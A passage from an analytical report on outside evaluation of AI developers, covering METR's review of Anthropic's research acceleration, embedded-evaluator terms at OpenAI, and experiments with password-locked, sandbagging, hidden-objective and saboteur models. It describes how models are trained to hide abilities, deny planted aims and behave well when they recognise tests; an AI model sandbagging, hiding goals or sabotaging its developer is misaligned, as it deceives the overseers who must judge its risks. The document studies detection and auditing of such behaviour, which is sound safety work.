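| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates how much METR didn't know. METR said the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

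Public scores could not settle whether the trend had changed lastingly or jumped once, but Anthropic's records helped. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR received scores for unreleased models and, for at least some of them, the date when most staff could start using them. Adding these newer models to the series made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

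In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports.

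### The public statement and the private evidence

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August report. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just under two and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

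METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public statement may have been true. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its earlier pace, while Anthropic compared it with the pace it would have without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be multiplying progress by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The true figure would be a little higher, because AI was already helping to some extent in the earlier period. But readers of the public report couldn't tell that Anthropic thought the factor might exceed two, and anyone deciding whether the company needed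 stronger protections would have wanted to know that.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

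Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help rivals speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A safety reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing methods for faster AI research would spread the danger that METR was measuring. But publishing them would also help Anthropic's competitors, so the company had a commercial motive to cut the same passages, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

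### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar pledge on September 12. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) explains Anthropic's reasoning. The company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. So it shows the information to evaluators, who report their conclusions and what evidence they can.

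Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR can publish its conclusions without a veto, though Anthropic can require redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, and the AI research organisations Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the newsletter writer Mowshowitz quotes statements about them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any pilot's terms.

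| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models, with employee-like access | Whether models work against their developers during training, testing and internal use | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Four months | Six weeks |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
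| Other limits on publication | No veto | Information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | No results about internal-only models |

Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. This is a serious limit, because the argument for working inside a company rests largely on risks that arise before release. Transluce will at least give its unredacted report to a group outside OpenAI's management, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also record its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can compare them with those of other assessments.

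Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors again. The four pilots concentrate on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and none would directly check a claim that a model can't help someone build a weapon.

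Critics mainly objected to the limits on talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee could therefore not tell Apollo privately about a missing test result.

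OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but agrees that they fall short of the promise, although he thinks they may satisfy OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

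### The dispute between Apollo Research and OpenAI

In early December 2026, Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI was limiting Apollo's whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot fell short of Apollo's standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and that researchers at Nightingale doubted Apollo could reach a definitive finding.

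The November announcements partly support Apollo. Apollo had said it would examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Records from one part of one model's training would not be enough to answer all four questions. OpenAI had also promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage alone, which sounds broader than Meinke's description.

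But the word "selected" left the choice of models open, and OpenAI had divided the work into two stages. The company may have meant to start with a narrow scope and widen it later. If so, the disagreement is partly about timing. The announcements don't specify who decides when the two sides disagree about the scope, and a clearer agreement would have listed the models and training runs in advance.

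Apollo had insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, outsiders might not have learned of the disagreement until the final reports, or at all.

### Trust, repetition and goodwill

When a developer redacts the evidence, the public has to rely on the evaluator's judgement. METR said that its November assessment left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". News coverage also simplifies that judgement. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

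Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. METR would reply that it takes no payment for its assessments, although it accepts access and free tokens from the companies. It has also published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, including that the February report's evidence was inadequate. This makes capture less likely, but it can't rule out a subtler bias in how METR interprets ambiguous evidence, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

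Outsiders also can't repeat an evaluation that relies on a developer's private records. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. A developer could reduce this problem by giving a second team the same records without the first team's conclusions. It could also agree to release redacted evidence after a year or two, when competitors would gain less from it. Neither step would make the evaluation as easy to check as a public benchmark, but two independent readings of the same evidence would be much more useful than one.

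Internal records are also limited to what the developer measured, even under better access terms. If its own testers never found the right scaffold for a model, the logs will accurately record a low score that understates what the model can do. METR neither asked for nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models in its November assessment. That was sensible for measuring the pace of research, but to check whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, an evaluator has to test the model as well as read the records.

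The last objection is that the developer can end the arrangement. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, and OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets further access. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. That makes refusals more embarrassing, which may be enough to deter them while companies want to look responsible. An evaluator whose finding could delay a profitable release has more reason to worry about losing access, because it may need the same company's permission to return.

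## Experiments with hidden capabilities: what each level of access finds

Supporters of deeper access say that querying a model misses abilities that fine-tuning it or examining its internals would reveal. This is hard to check on a commercial model, because if every method fails to bring out an ability, the model may lack it or the methods may be too weak. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the same difficulty with Anthropic's audits of its models, where the researchers had no way to know whether an audit had caught everything.

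Researchers deal with this problem by training an ability or a goal into a model, training the model not to reveal it, and giving the model to evaluators who don't know what was trained in. The researchers can then measure what each method finds, what it misses and how often it wrongly flags a harmless model.

Finding a planted ability is closer to checking a dangerous-capability claim than finding a planted aim is, because a model with a planted ability can do something its scores suggest it can't. A planted aim is a tendency the model doesn't admit to, such as flattering its users. Fine-tuning has done best at recovering abilities, while querying has done surprisingly well at finding aims.

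### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the design that most later work on abilities uses. They took a capable model and a much weaker one, and trained the capable model on two kinds of example:

(question, weak answer)  and  (password + question, strong answer)

The trained model answers about as badly as the weak one unless it is given the password, when it performs at full strength, which shows that it still has the ability. The researchers then try to recover the ability without the password. An evaluator who only asks ordinary questions gets a low score, which the researchers know is a false negative.

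*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes another common set-up, in which researchers leave the weights alone and use a prompt that tells the model to underperform and why. This is a weaker test than a password lock, because an evaluator who controls the whole prompt can delete the instruction. A password lock is in the weights, so the evaluator has to find a way past it.

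### What fine-tuning recovers

Greenblatt and colleagues locked open models with about 7 billion weights, training most of the models to imitate one with 1 billion weights. They tested programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining why a piece of code is wrong.

When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. On code explanations, the models improved quickly but never reached their full performance, probably because they couldn't imitate the example answers well.

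Training on one kind of mathematics problem also unlocked the other kinds, and in some tests this worked even when each subject had its own password. But training on subjects that the researchers had never locked helped much less.

Fine-tuning was less reliable without good examples. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama but often stayed well below their real ability. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this as a problem for Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used examples from an earlier Claude model. The same problem would arise for any dangerous task that no human or available model can demonstrate well.

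Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability on programming and code explanations after up to 32,000 graded attempts. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak at it that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

### Knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed

A developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by "unlearning", which means further training intended to erase it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the knowledge was gone in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight snapshots for each and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They then attacked these models with five methods that change only the input and six that tamper with the model's weights or activations.

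They measured success on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions about hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 70%. The results for four of the unlearning methods, using the best snapshot of each, were:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
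| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who tried only unusual inputs on the rerouted model would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Fine-tuning brought nearly all of it back within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. Tamper Attack Resistance held up best, but left the model barely able to write fluently.

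Most of the gain probably came from knowledge the models already had, though the training examples were biology papers and could have taught them something new. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. That is too little material to teach so much biology, and the models rarely rose above their original scores.

Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder check, the UK AI Security Institute supplied an input attack that the researchers running the defences had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what some future prompt could bring out, but the five exceptions show that a prompt can sometimes bring out more.

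The comparison probably understates how much an evaluator with only a customer's query access would miss. Two of the five input attacks use gradients to search for a prompt, so that evaluator couldn't run them directly. All 65 models came from one fairly small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

Charnock and colleagues cite this study as evidence that access to internal states such as activations makes testing more rigorous. But the most effective attacks used fine-tuning, which a developer can offer through an API without revealing activations. The study is therefore better evidence for giving evaluators fine-tuning access than for giving them activations.

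### A contest over sandbagging

In those experiments, the researchers already knew that a capability was hidden. An outside evaluator usually doesn't know this, and may miss a hidden capability or report one that doesn't exist. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic simulated this situation.

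A red team built five models. Two, named Cedar and Oak, were Llama-3.3-70B models that imitated the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B unless a password was present. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, while Oak did it only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits meant to mislead, such as overusing double negatives.

A "blue team" of three or four people then had to say which models were sandbagging. For 160 person-hours they could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could. Their confidence that each model was sandbagging changed as follows:

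| Model | Truth | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly without training access and two with it, both worse than guessing. Before it had training access, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. Yew was just Llama-3.1-8B with inert layers added to make it look bigger, so the team expected a stronger model and found its ordinary failures suspicious.

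Fine-tuning was still by far the most useful tool. For each task, the team took one transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, succeeding at it and repeatedly trained the model on that transcript. This restored Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to do the same for hacking challenges, so it trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in its hacking and wrongly cleared it. When the researchers later trained Oak on one hacking transcript, its score rose by about 35 points, which would probably have exposed it.

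But Oak's password raises its hacking score by only 13 points. The training therefore improved Oak by more than the red team had hidden, so the size of an improvement is a poor measure of how much a model was sandbagging. Harmless models improved too, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on a science test, so the blue team kept suspecting it.

These false alarms matter less for a dangerous-capability claim than for an accusation of sandbagging. If fine-tuning moves a model over the danger threshold, the result matters whether the earlier low score came from sandbagging or poor prompting. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus for now on training away possible sandbagging, because detecting it is harder.

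They also tried training the models not to refuse harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagger improved on any test and most scores got worse. Earlier studies had recovered abilities this way, often with training material closer to the test. Evaluators whose only access is to a helpful-only model could therefore miss hidden capabilities, since removing refusals may not stop a model from underperforming on the requests it answers.

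The contest's rules probably made querying look weaker than it would be against a model that sandbags by accident, because the red team could train its models to fool black-box tests but not tests that read activations. In a practice round with cruder models, the blue team did much better by reading transcripts, and it flagged none of the harmless models. Taylor and colleagues tested only ten models across both rounds, with a single blue team, so they give no general detection rates.

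### What the internals add

During the contest, the blue team also used deception probes, which correctly gave Cedar high scores across many tasks, although reading its transcripts never revealed the deception. But the probes also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, so the team couldn't tell how far to trust them and mostly ignored the correct warning about Cedar. After the contest, the researchers tried other ways of using the models' internals, with mixed results. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes raised a sandbagger's score, but it also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging.

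*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning as ways to recover locked abilities. According to a summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting could recover abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. The usual form of steering, which adds a fixed amount of some direction to the activations, failed on both. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

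Le and colleagues think that steering failed because it was the wrong kind of edit. They find the direction v that separates the model's activations when it is performing properly from those when it is underperforming. They then set the activation's position along v to a target, t:

h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv

The middle term removes the activation's current position, and the last term adds the position it has when the model performs properly. In one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked one was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the position about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then jumped. Removing the direction recovered only 26% of the lost performance, because it sets the position to 0, which is short of the jump. Setting the position to +68 recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

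The method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, matching fine-tuning each time. It also worked on two of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, but recovered only 44% of the gap on a third. A direction that Le and colleagues found with school science questions also unlocked answers about hazardous biology and hacking, so an evaluator could look for the lock without handling dangerous material.

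The direction is hard to find. Le and colleagues needed only two to five pairs of examples, but each pair included the model performing properly, which they got from the locked models by supplying the password. An outside evaluator doesn't have the password, and if the evaluator can already get honest answers from a model, much of the problem is solved. Le and colleagues also tried telling a model to underperform, but the direction they got that way didn't unlock a model whose lock was fine-tuned in.

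The method also failed on models with "circuit-breaking", a defence that diverts a model's activations every time the model runs. Che and colleagues tested a model that had undergone unlearning with the same technique, which they call representation rerouting, and fine-tuning raised its score from 26% to 66%. The two experiments aren't identical, but they suggest that retraining can overcome a defence that a fixed edit to the activations can't.

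Activation edits therefore have a narrow role in measuring capabilities. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that they require white-box access, and anyone with access to the weights can already recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning. The edits are still useful as a check because they don't permanently change the model or teach it anything. If setting one number in the activations raises a score by 40 points, the model very probably already had the ability. It is harder to be sure of this after fine-tuning.

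### Hidden aims, and what querying can find

In 2025 Anthropic ran a contest that gave teams different levels of access to the same model. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, had given the aim of pleasing reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They trained it on invented documents listing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the quirks, and it began exploiting the other five as well. They also trained it not to reveal the aim.

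Four teams investigated without knowing any of this:

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours until the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but only queried the model in practice | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Never, after more than 70 |

This result is stronger evidence for access to training data than for access to internals, because Team 3 didn't use the weights either. It got the model to produce some suggestive phrases, and was about to search for them in the training data when another search turned up the invented documents.

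Team 1 found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features people can label. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning, run with a small unrelated model, would have found the same documents from the same starting phrase. The autoencoder did succeed from some other starting points where the search failed. Marks and colleagues therefore concluded that such tools can help in principle, but did not claim that their contest had shown a practical advantage.

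The training data may also have made the contest easier than a real audit for anyone who had it. About 450 of the 4.5 million text samples the teams received were invented documents that stated the quirks outright.

Team 4 could have succeeded. Marks and colleagues later got the model to reveal important information in 11% of attempts by having it continue plain text about an AI assistant instead of replying as one. But they knew what they were looking for, unlike Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a similar model that any team can try its methods on (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

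The largest comparison favours black-box methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 tendencies in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They used two methods to plant each tendency and two to train the model to deny it, for a total of 56 models. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's guesses, up to ten, was right.

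| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, with a second model generating many varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the opening of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. Five tools that use the models' internals helped a little on the easiest group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the same tools slightly lowered the success rate. On the hardest group, the best tool of any kind added only 2.1 percentage points.

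The tools provided with the access mattered as much as the access itself. Text continuation without the second model scored no better than ordinary chat, and the agent never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs. An agent may do badly with activations because it is poor at using them, and a skilled person or a model newer than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better.

The best black-box tools also need more than a normal chat window. A developer can stop customers from having the model continue raw text or from writing the start of its answer, so an evaluator might need special permission to use these methods. AuditBench didn't include fine-tuning, so it is a poor guide to whether evaluators need fine-tuning access.

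Querying did best in an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent then produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of these and with each of two harmless models. A researcher who audits real releases correctly identified all five as saboteurs or harmless within two hours. The agent's summary exposed only one saboteur, because the agent missed the incriminating transcripts among thousands of others.

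That result is easy to overrate, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide. One saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The result is good evidence that a careful person reading transcripts can catch a careless saboteur, but little evidence about whether they could catch a careful one.

### The results by level of access

The studies measured different things, so their percentages aren't comparable with one another. The table lists what each level recovered or missed.

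| Study | Queries and prompts | Fine-tuning | Activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Not a fair test, because the locks weren't built to resist clever prompts | Recovered most abilities; weaker without good examples | Not tested |
| *The Elicitation Game* | Recovered multiple-choice answers; missed code | Recovered both | Ordinary steering failed |
| Che and colleagues | Missed most of the suppressed knowledge | Recovered most of it | Activation attacks helped predict which prompts would work |
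| Taylor and colleagues | Missed Cedar; wrongly accused harmless models | Recovered both sandbaggers' abilities, one only after the contest | Probes flagged Cedar but also reacted to harmless habits |
| Le and colleagues | Not the focus | Recovered the abilities | Matched fine-tuning, given examples of honest performance |
| Marks and colleagues | Failed alone; succeeded with training data | Not tested | Found the aim fastest, but a simple search could have matched it |
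| AuditBench | Up to 58.0% | Not tested | Below the best black-box tools |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Identified all five models | Not tested | Not needed |

Evaluators with weaker access fairly clearly miss some planted abilities, and adding fine-tuning makes the biggest difference. No study in the table shows activations recovering an ability that fine-tuning missed. For planted aims, better tools for querying have so far helped more than access to internals.

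### Do planted abilities resemble natural ones?

The amount of training needed to recover an ability is the best clue to how deeply it was hidden, and in most cases it was very small:

| How the ability was hidden | Training that recovered it |
|---|---|
| Password lock, long answers (Greenblatt and colleagues) | Often one good example |
| Password lock, multiple choice (Greenblatt and colleagues) | A few hundred examples |
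| Unlearning (Che and colleagues) | At most 128 examples |
| Imitation of a weaker model (Taylor and colleagues) | One example for each task |

One reason is that researchers usually add the lock at the end, to a model that has already learned the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with a small model that learned simple functions. When they trained the lock in from the beginning, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. That is still a small number, but the task was far simpler than any dangerous task.

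A lock is also a simple switch, as the sudden jump in the Qwen model suggests. A natural failure to show an ability might depend on the situation in a much more complicated way. Because researchers deliberately train the strong behaviour into the model, it may also be easier to bring out than an ability a model picked up incidentally. These differences make fine-tuning look easier and more reliable than it might be on a model that nobody deliberately locked.

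Le and colleagues offer some evidence against the worry about passwords. Instead of using a password, they used reinforcement learning to make models answer wrongly whenever a prompt looked like an evaluation, and they varied the wording. One model got 85% right normally and 4% when the prompt looked like a test, and their method recovered about 99% of the difference. But the researchers still chose the behaviour and rewarded it, and the method again relied on examples from outside the supposed test.

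A model that underperforms for its own reasons could be harder to deal with than any of these. Taylor and colleagues note that it could do well during training so that training changes little, then underperform afterwards. Under reinforcement learning, it could avoid good answers so consistently that there would be none to reward. A password-locked model doesn't use these strategies. But a real sandbagger may be easier to catch, because it might have to work out in its written reasoning when and how to fail, while Cedar was trained to underperform and gave no sign of it.

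Unlearned models are the most realistic of the group, since a developer could ship one in good faith. Taylor and colleagues warn that poor unlearning could accidentally teach a model to sandbag. If a company claims in a system card that it removed dangerous knowledge from a model, the results of Che and colleagues are a strong reason to let outsiders fine-tune the model before anyone relies on the claim.

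These experiments measure how well each method works when a model has a hidden ability, but not how often real models have one. Password locks also cover only abilities that some prompt could bring out, so experiments that use them don't measure the gains from better scaffolds and tools. In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, where nobody had planted a hidden ability, specialist training added little. All of these results are consistent with the view that current models rarely hide abilities and that fine-tuning access would usually change little.

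### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would use a current model without planting a hidden capability in it. A developer would first spend months bringing out the model's best performance on, say, a set of hacking tasks, and keep the score secret. Outside teams of similar skill would then test the same model for the same number of hours. The developer would randomly assign each team one of three levels of access to a version without safeguards: queries only, queries and fine-tuning, or queries, fine-tuning and activations. The test would measure how often each group reached the developer's score, and whether any group beat it.

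Comparing outside teams' scores with the developer's score on the same model would avoid the question of whether a planted ability resembles a natural one. It would also measure how far a weaker result falls below a stronger one, which is what matters in practice. The developer's score isn't the model's true limit, but a team that scored far below it would certainly have missed something.

The developer should include several models, because any one of them might have no hidden capability left to find. A few should have capabilities deliberately hidden in different ways, including locks trained in early and sandbagging learned through reinforcement. Some should be harmless models with odd habits, to measure false alarms. The tasks should include long agentic work, since most existing studies use short questions with clear answers. The experiment should also include reasoning models. Taylor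 and colleagues point out that training these models on another model's examples could disrupt their own way of reasoning, in which case the low-effort method of using a single example might stop working.

The experiment would need far more teams than the contests so far. Suppose querying finds a hidden ability half the time and fine-tuning finds it 80% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would have to complete about

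0.41 × (2.8 / 0.3)² ≈ 36 audits

where 0.41 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2. Taylor and colleagues' blue team had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 for each. At that rate, 36 audits would take about 1,700 hours for each level of access, which is close to a year of one person's work. That is affordable for a large developer, though finding enough skilled people who don't know the answers could be harder. AI agents like those in AuditBench could run many more audits, but a result from agents that don't know how to use activations would say little about what a skilled human team could do with them.

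## What outside evaluators have been given, and whether their results matched

Until a developer runs such an experiment, the best evidence about real models comes from the tests outsiders have already run. If weak access often hid dangerous abilities, evaluators with better access should sometimes have reached a different conclusion from the developer's. Outsiders have disagreed with developers several times, but usually because the two sides counted successes differently, tested different versions of a model, or had different records.

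### From one week to four

METR's list of its model reports begins in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. In late 2024 the Institute and its US counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The two institutes compared each model with earlier ones instead of repeating the developer's own tests, so their results were better evidence of progress than of whether a particular published score was right.

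METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release in February 2025, according to a copy of its report on Longterm Wiki. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators also had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research measured low rates of deception in Sonnet 4.5, but worried that the model was behaving well because it recognised the tests.

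OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it completes tasks that take a person that long half the time. Three months later, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Many of METR's checks that it wasn't badly underestimating that model relied on assurances from OpenAI.

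### The 2026 releases

METR has tested most of Anthropic's recent models through an API. According to hugobowne's *METR*, Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. For Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. METR then had ten business days with each of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, half the time the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. In its Opus 5.5 report, METR (2026) says it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with Anthropic's thresholds.

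OpenAI lists an unusually wide range of outside testers for GPT-5.5: SecureBio, Apollo Research, the security company Irregular, the UK Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both government bodies received a version close to the one OpenAI launched and another that refused less. OpenAI gives dates only for SecureBio's work, so readers can't tell how long the others had. The contents list of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 system card also includes biological testing with CAISI.

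Outside results for Google's models are harder to compare with the company's own. Google has given the UK Institute early access to Gemini models, but none of the fifteen reports on METR's list covers a Google model. METR did see raw reasoning from Google's best internal models for its Frontier Risk Report on whether agents could escape control inside the company, but that work produced no score to compare with a Gemini model card.

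| Model | Evaluator | Access and time | Outside result | Compared with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (late 2024) | UK and US institutes | Pre-release versions | Comparison with earlier models | No matching score |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Pre-release, from four weeks before launch | Time horizon of 2 h 17 min | OpenAI told METR there was no conflict |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research and UK Institute | Pre-release, under a week | Low deception rates (Apollo) | Apollo doubted the result reflected real use |
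| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Time not given | Time horizon of 2 h 42 min | Relied on OpenAI's assurances |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | METR | Pre-release snapshot | 4 of 5 research insights; weak judgement | Different test |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Filters off, refusals left in, 8 days | Above all expert scores on knowledge tests; agent tests unclear | Fits OpenAI's "High" rating |
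| GPT-5.5 | CAISI | Launch and reduced-refusal versions | Marginal hacking gain in expert probing | Smaller gain than OpenAI described |
| GPT-5.5 | UK Institute | Launch and reduced-refusal versions | Finished a simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts | Fits OpenAI's "High" rating |
| GPT-5.5 | Irregular | Not given | Solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios | Fits OpenAI's "High" rating |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | METR | API, little extra information | Roughly on trend; no upper bound | Consistent, according to Anthropic |
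| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Launch and railfree versions, raw reasoning | No time horizon METR trusted | Relied partly on OpenAI's scores |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | Launch and railfree versions | Refusal from one, record score from the other | The result depended on access |
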